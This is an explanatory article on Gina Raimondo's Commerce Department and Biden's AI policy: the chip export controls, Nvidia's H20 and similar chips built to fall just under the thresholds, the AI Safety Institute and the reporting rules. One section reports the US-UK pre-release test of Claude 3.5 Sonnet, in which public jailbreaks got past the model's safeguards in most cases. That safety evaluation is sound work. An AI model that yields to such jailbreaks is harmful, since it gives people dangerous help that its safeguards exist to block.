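# Gina Raimondo's Commerce Department and Biden's AI policy

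## How the Commerce Department came to carry Biden's AI policy

Gina Raimondo was the United States Secretary of Commerce under President Joe Biden from March 2021 to January 2025. Her department wrote the rules that stopped companies from selling the most powerful AI chips to China and set up a government institute to test advanced AI models. It also began to pay out subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (the CHIPS Act), which funds semiconductor factories and research in the United States. Much of this work is still in dispute. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, argued that the export rules damaged American leadership. House Republicans complained that the department too often put the business of individual companies ahead of national security. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day Raimondo left office.

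Before joining Biden's cabinet, Raimondo founded a venture capital firm, Point Judith Capital, and later became Rhode Island's treasurer and its first woman governor, according to her official Commerce Department biography, *Gina M. Raimondo*. She told CBS News in *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on U.S. microchip production* (2024) that when Biden offered her the job in late 2020, she first wondered what a commerce secretary does. Biden wanted her to help rebuild American manufacturing, which mattered to her personally because her father had lost his job when the watchmaker Bulova moved its Rhode Island factory to China. She has continued to speak about AI since leaving office, and Axios' *Raimondo charts moderate AI lane, leaves door open to 2028 run* (2026) describes her as a possible Democratic presidential candidate.

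Commerce was an unlikely place for AI policy. Its main business had been promoting American companies abroad, and its agencies did unrelated work such as monitoring the weather and measuring contaminants in household dust. But Congress had passed no general law on AI, so the administration had to use existing agencies' powers under other laws, and Commerce held several of the useful ones.

### What the department could and could not compel

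The strongest of these powers belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US export controls, the rules that forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and BIS administers that authority. It lists the controlled goods, receives licence applications and can refuse them. BIS chairs a process that also includes the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which did not always agree with Commerce on AI chips.

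Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can also restrict goods made outside the United States if their production depends on American technology. *Walling Off China* (2025), a Wire China investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes how the first Trump administration used the rule in 2020 to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying the Chinese company Huawei, even though TSMC's chips never passed through the United States. Biden's officials later applied the rule to AI chips bound for China.

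The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency, has no comparable authority. It publishes guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework, which companies may follow or ignore. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government's body for testing advanced AI models, was part of NIST and also lacked such authority, so it tested companies' models by agreement with them.

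The CHIPS office had $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research, and it could attach conditions to its awards. Those conditions applied only to companies that took a grant.

Of the three, only BIS could forbid a company to make a sale. None could stop an American company from releasing an AI model at home, however dangerous it was. This is a large part of why the policy that followed was strict about hardware exports but mostly voluntary for software built in the United States.

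### The Russia controls of 2022

Raimondo dates her understanding of these powers to the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In an Associated Press interview as she left office, carried in Rhode Island PBS's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Offers a Parting Shot at Trump*, she recalled sitting in a secure room at the department while Biden spoke by video link with his national security aides. Biden assigned her to lead a coalition of 36 countries in restricting Russia's economy. She called it "a real eureka moment" about the department's tools and how far national security had come to depend on technology.

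Missiles, drones and tanks all contain semiconductors, and a chip shortage in 2021 had forced American carmakers to cut production. Raimondo expected an army that could not buy chips to run into the same trouble, though she warned Biden that the effect would be gradual. She often cited reports of Russians taking chips out of dishwashers and refrigerators to put into military equipment as evidence that the controls had worked.

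Those reports show only that chips became harder for Russia to get, not that it went without them. When CBS News suggested to Raimondo in 2024 that the Russians were successfully getting around the ban, she agreed but defended the controls by saying they had made the war harder to fight. The question of whether controls are still worth having when they can be evaded came up again over China.

The White House had arrived at the idea earlier, while thinking about China. The Wire China reports that by the end of 2021, Biden's staff had already decided to use the foreign direct product rule against Chinese chip and AI companies. At a Christmas party that year, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan asked why the United States should not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. Two people familiar with the matter gave this account. It is compatible with Raimondo's, since she was describing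 when she herself saw the point, but it means the technique she discovered in early 2022 was already part of a White House plan.

### What Executive Order 14110 gave Commerce to do

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 separate requirements in the order. Commerce was responsible for 24 of them and the Executive Office of the President for 25, far more than anyone else. The Executive Office's tasks were divided among several bodies, with the largest share, 12, going to the Office of Management and Budget, so Commerce had the longest list of any single department or office. Stanford HAI also cautioned that raw counts are a poor guide to how much each task mattered, and some of Commerce's 24 mattered much more than others.

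The most forceful assignment relied on a power that Commerce did not normally use on AI companies. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, and directed the secretary to require reports from developers of the largest models. The reports had to cover their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take about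 twelve days to reach the 10^26 threshold.

Developers had to tell the government what they were doing, but they did not need its permission to continue.

The department's other main tasks, and what the administration said about them by the order's first anniversary, were these:

| Task | Deadline after signing | What the administration reported |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports on the largest models and computing clusters | 90 days | Companies had submitted reports; Commerce had proposed a rule to make them quarterly |
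| Propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models | 90 days | Commerce had proposed a draft rule |
| Write guidelines for safe AI development and for red-team testing | 270 days | NIST and AISI had published voluntary frameworks |
| Report on ways to label and detect AI-generated content | 240 days | Commerce had sent its final report to the White House |
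| Plan US work on international AI standards | 270 days | Commerce had completed a plan |

Most of the right-hand column comes from the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). That announcement also listed a report on models whose weights anyone can download, new guidance on patents for AI-assisted inventions, and the creation of AISI, which had by then signed agreements with two leading developers and tested one new model before its release. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published for the same anniversary, reported that federal agencies had completed all of the more than one hundred actions due in the first year on schedule.

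Outsiders could check only part of this. NIST published its frameworks, but the companies' reports to the government were not made public. In January 2024 the White House declared the reporting requirement implemented, but the Stanford HAI tracker listed it as "in progress", partly because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to comply. The tracker's last progress update was in June 2024, before the 270-day deadlines, so it cannot be used to check the later claims.

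Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. He had promised to do so, saying it hindered innovation. Commerce lost the reporting scheme, which depended on the order, but the chip controls and factory grants rested on acts of Congress and remained in place. The administration also kept AISI, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

### Who made the policy

By 2024 many people described Commerce as the department leading Biden's AI policy and Raimondo as the person in charge of it. Will Henshall gave the fullest account of this view in a TIME profile, *How U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is navigating America's AI future* (2024). He wrote that Biden had made her his "point woman", responsible for controlling access to the chips that train the most advanced AI systems and ensuring that those systems were safe. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told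 the magazine that she had moved the department to the centre of the government's work on new technology. Three months later TIME put her on its list of the hundred most influential people in AI, and TIME's *Gina Raimondo* (2024) argued that the executive order in effect made her department central to national policy.

The Stanford count is solid evidence for this view. So is a national security memorandum of October 2024, which made AISI the centre of the government's testing of advanced models. Smith's praise is weaker evidence because he advised Raimondo and his company had a large stake in her decisions.

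The order itself is evidence that the White House, rather than Commerce, led Biden's AI policy. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the order's creation, according to Politico's *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* (2023). Biden then went through the text with his aides in the Oval Office, in a half-hour meeting that Fortune (2023) reports ran 70 minutes. The order also created a White House council to coordinate the agencies, chaired by whoever held Reed's post. The Secretary of Commerce was one of its more than two dozen members.

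The White House played an even larger part in chip policy. In a September 2022 speech, Sullivan set the goal of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" over China in technologies such as semiconductors, where the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead. The plan came mostly from people outside Commerce. The Wire China traces it to analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, and at a commission on AI that Congress had set up. By 2021 several of them had taken posts in the White House science office and at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. Former officials named one of these analysts, Tarun Chhabra, as a key architect of the controls. Some, including a former Commerce official, said he knew from his first day what he wanted to do.

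Sullivan has since claimed the policy as his own. In *Jake Sullivan*, he told the interviewer Jordan Schneider that he had created a new directorate for technology and national security and regarded semiconductor export controls as his responsibility. He also described himself as an advocate and designer of industrial policy on chips, which includes part of the CHIPS programme. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he explained that before the release of ChatGPT his team believed AI would transform nearly everything and computing power would decide who led in it, so limiting China to chips one generation behind the best was not enough. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, an interview from January 2026, also treats the controls as his. Other officials' accounts support him on this, though a former official has reasons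 to exaggerate his own role.

Commerce could not set the chip controls alone. While it was revising them in 2023, officials from several departments argued for months about how powerful a chip China should still be able to buy, the question that mattered most to Nvidia. Commerce under Raimondo proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equal to the A800, which the company had designed to fit under the first set of limits, but the other three departments and the White House refused. The Wire China's account relies on one unnamed person for this detail, although four former officials confirmed the wider argument. Raimondo did not always favor looser rules, and she supported extending the controls to more countries.

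Commerce still did much that the White House could not have done itself. BIS drafted the rules and kept rewriting them as the technology changed. Raimondo pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to bring their controls on chipmaking equipment closer to the American ones, and by one account was ready to threaten them. She also had more freedom on the CHIPS Act, having helped win votes for it from both parties and then overseen its awards.

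Events after 2025 offer a rough check on this division of labour. The second Trump administration closed the technology directorate at the National Security Council. The export control law stayed the same, yet work on a long-term strategy for AI chips slowed, and Nvidia's chief executive took his case directly to the president. The comparison is imperfect because BIS also lost at least 30 per cent of its policy and licensing staff and Trump wanted different things from China. Even so, it suggests that the department's legal powers mattered as much as they did under Biden because people in the White House had a plan for using them. Commerce's main role was to turn the policy into rules, tests and grants rather than to originate it.

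### Raimondo's position

In public Raimondo defended the whole of that policy as her own, and her case for it was consistent. She argued that the United States should keep its lead in AI, which she told TIME was the best way to protect national security against dangers such as AI-assisted cybercrime and bioterrorism. In May 2024 she told NPR (2024) that American companies and models led the world and would continue to do so. She wanted to keep the best chips from China because its military would use them, but she wanted trade to continue in the great majority of other goods. She also wanted the government to test the most capable models without slowing the companies that build them. She saw no conflict between safety and innovation, and argued to allied governments in November 2024 that the first was good for the second.

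## Export controls and Nvidia's redesigned chips

Commerce wanted to keep the best chips from China while other trade continued, so it had to define "best" in numbers. Raimondo called the threshold a "cut line". Companies could freely sell chips below it to China but needed a licence to sell chips above it, which BIS would normally refuse. BIS drew the line in October 2022 and moved it in October 2023. Both times, Nvidia brought out chips for the Chinese market that fell just below the line.

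### The first line and the A800

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered a chip only if it reached both of two thresholds. The first was a speed of 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, as eeNews Europe reported. BIS later named the speed in trillions multiplied by the bit length "total processing performance" (TPP), which is 4,800 at this threshold. The second was an interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), according to the law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

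BIS tested interconnect speed as well as processing speed because training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If the links between them are slow, fast chips spend much of their time waiting. Testing for both let BIS target the chips best suited to large training clusters without restricting other fast chips.

Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, and its interconnect runs at 600 GB/s, so it narrowly met both of the rule's conditions. A month after the rule, Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that Chinese sellers were advertising a replacement called the A800, with an interconnect of 400 GB/s. Nvidia did not change the processing speed, but the slower interconnect was enough to avoid the restriction because the rule covered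 only chips that met both conditions. Nvidia later slowed the interconnect on its faster H100 as well and sold that version in China as the H800.

An industry analyst told Lee that the slower link was a clear downgrade for a data centre using thousands of chips together. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to think the downgrade was too small. It wrote in its 2023 revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, that some chips the first rule didn't cover offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Later experience supports BIS. According to IFP, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the models that startled Washington in early 2025 largely on H800s and a later Nvidia chip, the H20.

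### The second line and the H20

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test and kept the 4,800 speed threshold. That alone restricted the A800 and H800. But a Chinese buyer could still have assembled a powerful cluster from more of the slower chips, so BIS also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres.

CSET, the Georgetown think tank, explained the choice. Officials probably wanted to lower the speed threshold to 1,600, but doing only that would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Density separates new designs from old ones because newer manufacturing fits more computation into the same area. For chips meant for data centres, the rule set two levels of control:

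| Level | Chips covered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary licence, normally refused for China | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more |
| Notice to BIS 25 days before shipping to China | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

The speeds in these calculations are "dense" ones. Chipmakers often advertise "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip zeros and are typically twice as high. With dense speeds from Nvidia's specifications, and those reported in the trade press for the H20, the chips compare as follows:

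| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Density | Interconnect (GB/s) | Covered in 2022? | Covered in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the new rule and did not even have to notify BIS of a sale. The chip's TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, about 1 per cent below the 2,400 at which notification would have begun. Its die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have triggered notification by the other route. The large die helped, because the same speed on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres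 would have pushed the density to 3.2 or above.

In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security described the density test as a way to "preempt future workarounds." Twenty-three days later, Patel, Nishball and Xie reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023) that Nvidia already had samples of the H20 and two smaller chips, "perfectly straddling the line" on speed and density.

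They also reported that the H20 was more than 20 per cent faster than the banned H100 at inference, the work of running a language model after training, even though it had only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes per second, roughly a fifth more than the H100's 3.35. The rule did not limit memory speed. It no longer limited interconnect speed either, so Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 GB/s.

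### What Raimondo said in December 2023

Raimondo addressed the redesigns on 2 December 2023 at the Reagan National Defense Forum, a yearly gathering of defence officials and executives in California. *'We cannot let China get these chips'* (Martin, 2023) quotes her warning that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line in a way that let China "do AI", "I'm going to control it the very next day". She told chip executives in the audience, who she knew were "a little cranky" about lost sales, that national security mattered more than short-term revenue. She also complained that BIS's budget was only $200 million, about the cost of a few fighter jets, and asked Congress for more.

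Nine days later she sounded much friendlier. In a Reuters interview carried by the Cyprus Mail, she said Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China", because most of them would have commercial uses. But she said the government could not allow the sale of the most powerful chips, which would let China train frontier models, the most capable of their time. She said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told her a week earlier, "Tell us the rules, we'll work with you."

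The two statements can describe a single policy under which Nvidia may sell chips below the limit and Commerce will change the limit if a new chip defeats its purpose. But they define that purpose differently. In the interview, the test was whether a chip would help China train frontier models, while at the forum it was whether a redesigned chip would let China "do AI", which is true of almost any data-centre chip. The H20 was slow at training but very good at inference, so a company that had read both statements could not have known whether Raimondo meant to allow it.

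She later said that controls must be "precision strikes", which is closer to the narrower test she gave Reuters.

### Objections from both directions

When the A800 appeared, Nvidia defended it by saying that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. This is a good argument, because an agency publishes a numerical threshold so that companies can tell what they may sell, and a threshold that moves whenever a company complies with it gives them little guidance. Raimondo partly accepted the point when she told Reuters that Nvidia wanted "to do the right thing". But BIS had published its rules as interim ones, open to revision, and had not promised Nvidia that a particular number would last.

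Others in industry objected to the cost. Losing the right to sell the A100 freely put about $400 million of Nvidia's sales in a single quarter at risk. By late 2023 the company held more than 90 per cent of China's $7 billion AI chip market, and analysts told Reuters that the new curbs would probably create openings for Chinese competitors. One member of Congress passed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS officials replied that they shared the concern about controls that only the United States imposed. They were reluctant to give companies more time, because a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

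Huang went further in April 2026, telling a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Chinese suppliers have taken much of that market. It is hard to say how much the American controls caused this, because Beijing has also held back imports of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to license.

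Advocates of tighter controls had the opposite complaint. IFP argued in 2025 that inference had become part of building frontier models as well as running them. Developers use it to generate training data and to train models on practice problems, and newer models reason at length before they answer. In IFP's view, a rule designed around training speed therefore failed to cover a chip that had become valuable for frontier work. It proposed limiting memory bandwidth or banning data-centre chips packaged with the fast memory that BIS already controlled when sold separately.

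The think tank was equally critical of enforcement. Huawei had obtained more than two million advanced chip dies from TSMC through shell companies. News of planned limits on fast memory leaked nearly six months before BIS imposed them in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. BIS also could not effectively track chips after export. Raimondo's complaint about her budget supports this criticism, although more money would not have fixed a threshold that left out memory speed.

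### The promise and the record

Commerce did not act "the very next day" on any of the redesigned chips. Nvidia confirmed the A800 on 7 November 2022, and BIS announced the rule restricting it on 17 October 2023, just over eleven months later. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before Commerce restricted it. Both delays came before Raimondo's speech, so they show the department's earlier pace rather than a broken promise.

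The H20 is the fairer test, because its existence was public before she spoke and she stayed in office for more than thirteen months afterwards without restricting it. The Trump administration restricted it in April 2025, telling Nvidia that the chip would need a licence because of the risk that it would end up in Chinese supercomputers. By then China had roughly a million H20s, by IFP's estimate, and Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million more for over $16 billion.

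The law did not require BIS to wait so long. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement without a new rule. It used such letters to restrict the A100 in August 2022, before the first rule was ready. IFP argued that BIS could also have stopped the large H20 orders under an existing ban on supplying Chinese supercomputers. To comply with that ban, the buyers would have had to spread the 1.3 million chips over almost 500 data centres.

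Other departments had wanted a lower limit than Commerce did in 2023, so their resistance probably doesn't explain the delay. A better defence of Commerce is that the H20 passed the test Raimondo gave Reuters. It was a poor chip for training, and IFP itself says inference became important for frontier development in roughly 2024. Her department could reasonably have left the chip alone in December 2023, but doing so was much harder to justify by the end of 2024. She had also promised to move faster than the yearly revisions that CSET understood the administration to be planning.

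### The AI diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, in Raimondo's last full week in office, BIS extended its chip controls far beyond China. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy nearly without limit, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained barred from buying them. Most other countries faced a national ceiling equivalent to roughly 50,000 advanced chips over several years, with more allowed for data-centre operators that met security conditions. IFP notes that these conditions included being able to verify where the chips were. The framework also put the weights of the most capable closed models under export control for the first time.

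Raimondo defended the AI diffusion rule as a way to keep America's lead in AI and build a network of trusted countries around American technology, without stifling innovation. The strongest argument for the rule was that it would limit smuggling. If Chinese companies could obtain chips through third countries, a ban on sales to China alone would not stop them, but a cap on how many chips each country could receive would at least limit how many could be diverted.

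The same day, Nvidia criticized the framework as an overreach that the outgoing administration had drafted in secret. It argued that the rules would control ordinary computing worldwide, including technology already in gaming computers, and would push customers towards other suppliers without making America safer. Governments in the middle group also disliked the framework because it ranked some American partners below others. The framework is also hard to reconcile with "precision strikes", because it would have imposed quotas on buyers in countries such as Portugal and India to keep chips from buyers in China.

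The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to comply with its main provisions. Nobody can therefore say whether the framework would have reduced smuggling or cost American companies business, as Nvidia feared.

### From the H20 to the H200

The restriction on the H20 did not last either. In July 2025, after lobbying by Huang, the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Trump announced that he would also allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory.

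This was a much larger change, because the H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold and almost seven times the H20's. It is clearly among the chips Raimondo had told Reuters Nvidia could not sell. In January 2026 BIS began to review H200 applications one by one, subject to security conditions, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff by routing the chips through the United States. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

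Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found in July that H200 deliveries to China were still negligible, although more buyers had licences. ByteDance and Tencent received the first approved deliveries in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company's American allowance was thought to be as high as 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

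Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why. At that point the Chinese government was keeping out more H200s than the US government was. According to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

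### Smuggling and rented chips

Banned chips also reached China without licences. For years Nvidia denied that its most advanced products were among them. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

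Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US authorities are investigating over the suspected diversion of chips to China. The October 2023 rule, issued under Raimondo, closed one route around the controls by requiring a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever its data centres were. Chris McGuire describes what Megaspeed did next in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing on New York Times reporting. Three weeks after the rule, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singaporean entity, and four days later it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed up Alibaba as its main customer and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Its suppliers needed no licence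 because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of the government's investigation, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list in June 2025. McGuire reports that other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. The senators could not establish how many chips had reached China, which McGuire considers the most important question. Without that number, nobody can tell how much of their intended effect the controls have had.

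Chinese companies could also use the chips without importing them, by renting time on them in foreign data centres. BIS asked for comments on this in October 2023, and CSET expected a rule within a year, but BIS did not issue one until November 2026. The rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, all of which would have faced quotas under Raimondo's diffusion framework.

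*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's own announcement, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing this rule, not BIS. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen that happen (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

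## The AI Safety Institute as "not a regulator", and whether safety helps innovation

Unlike the chip rules, which had the force of law, the AI Safety Institute depended on companies' consent. Raimondo announced it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, about two weeks after BIS tightened the chip limits in October 2023. The British government was launching its own institute at the summit. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) described a combination of voluntary measures and the reporting requirements in Executive Order 14110. The institute would develop standards and places to test models.

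The institute was small, with a first budget of $10 million, a twentieth of BIS's, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House, where she had helped write the executive order, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. A consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other bodies advised the institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's AI Roundtable* lists Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Pfizer among those at a discussion held for the launch. Some companies whose models the institute might test were therefore also advising it on how to test them.

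Raimondo published a strategy for the institute in May 2024, as governments met in Seoul for a second AI summit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* acknowledged that the field lacked standard measurements and mature testing methods, so the institute would work on the science first and then spread good practice. She also announced an international network of similar institutes. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements in August, and the ten-member network met in San Francisco in November.

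### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

That same week the American and British institutes published their first joint pre-release test of a model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the testers asked it questions, usually with another model marking the answers, and gave it software tools and tasks to complete within a limited number of steps. Scientists also watched it work. Machine-learning specialists tried to break its safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

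For comparison, the institutes used the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. The main capability scores were these:

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cybersecurity challenges | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving other AI models (100% = the most that humans achieved) | US | 57% | 48% |
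| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. In the first row, the upgraded model solved 13 challenges and the best of the other models solved 14. NIST warned that small differences could be within the margin of error.

On multiple-choice questions about biology research tasks, the model did about as well as the other models and, in most cases, much worse than human experts. When the American testers gave it bioinformatics tools, it sometimes beat the experts. A test of the model alone would have understated what a user with ordinary scientific software could do with it. Publicly available jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards in most cases, and the British team could also get past them routinely.

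*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the Center for AI Policy, a safety advocacy group, called these significant shortcomings and argued that they showed why the institute's work mattered. But answering research questions is a long way from building a weapon, and the institutes cautioned that the jailbreak results could not settle how risky the model was. They gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, but they did not say whether it should do so and had no pass mark for deciding. They later tested OpenAI's o1 in a similar way, although NIST lists only three areas for that test, none of them safeguards.

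### "It shouldn't be released"

In her speech to the San Francisco meeting, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, Raimondo made two statements that are hard to reconcile. She said, "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released," and shortly afterward called the institute "not a regulator, but rather a body of scientific excellence".

Taken literally, the second statement describes a licensing system. She had just said that governments need to know AI systems are safe, so "we" most naturally means governments, and a drug regulator similarly keeps products off the market until it certifies them. But no American agency certified AI models, and the institute had just published a test without concluding whether the model was safe, so her condition, applied strictly, would have held back every frontier model.

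She was more likely telling developers how they ought to behave. Elsewhere in the speech "we" means everyone building the technology, and she closed by asking her audience to develop it at a pace that worked for all humanity. If so, there is no contradiction, but developers still judge their own models. She also insisted that none of this was about slowing innovation, which is hard to reconcile with asking for a more deliberate pace.

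She had been plainer about the limits in a May interview with NPR (Tri States Public Radio, *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act"*). She promised to test "all of the most sophisticated models" before the public could use them. When the host, Ari Shapiro, asked whether the institute could stop a company from doing something harmful, she replied that Congress would have to act before there could be fines or criminal penalties. The first two testing agreements came three months later, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not sign theirs until May 2026.

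A company that refused to take part faced no penalty. The institute could not demand the company's model or delay its release. It could test the public version afterwards, publish what it found and warn other agencies. A company that cooperated could still release a model that had done badly in the institute's tests.

### The reporting rule

The reports on large models were the compulsory part of the plan, although at Bletchley Raimondo said only that Commerce would "ask" for them. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) described the start of mandatory reporting in January 2024. That September, BIS proposed a regular duty under which companies would have reported every quarter if they were above either of the order's main thresholds or planned to pass one within six months. The thresholds were 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations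 per second for a computing cluster.

The rule would have covered developers that had no agreement with AISI. But it would have relied on the developers' own tests and, like the order, would not have let BIS block a release. BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order, and the rule went no further.

### Too weak or too strong

Many safety advocates cared most that the institute could not stop a release. If a test shows that a model could help someone make a weapon, a voluntary system relies on the developer to hold the model back, even though the developer has spent heavily on it and has competitors close behind. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* similarly complained in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or the leading companies is legally required to listen to the testers.

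In the NPR interview, Raimondo answered that her department was working on the science and the standards and that penalties were up to Congress. That is legally correct. However, in San Francisco she recommended the institute's work to industry partly as a way to avoid "overly burdensome regulation", an argument that supporters of a new statute don't usually make. She may have wanted a light law with real penalties, but she did not say on either occasion what it should contain.

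Republican critics and some in industry feared that the institute would become a regulator without any such law. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, made this complaint in June 2025, when he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as MeriTalk reported. He didn't identify a standard that had limited anyone, and the institute's standards were all voluntary. But voluntary standards can become binding in practice when government buyers write them into contracts or courts treat them as the measure of reasonable care. A company that needs export licences from Commerce may also hesitate to refuse when another part of Commerce asks to test its model.

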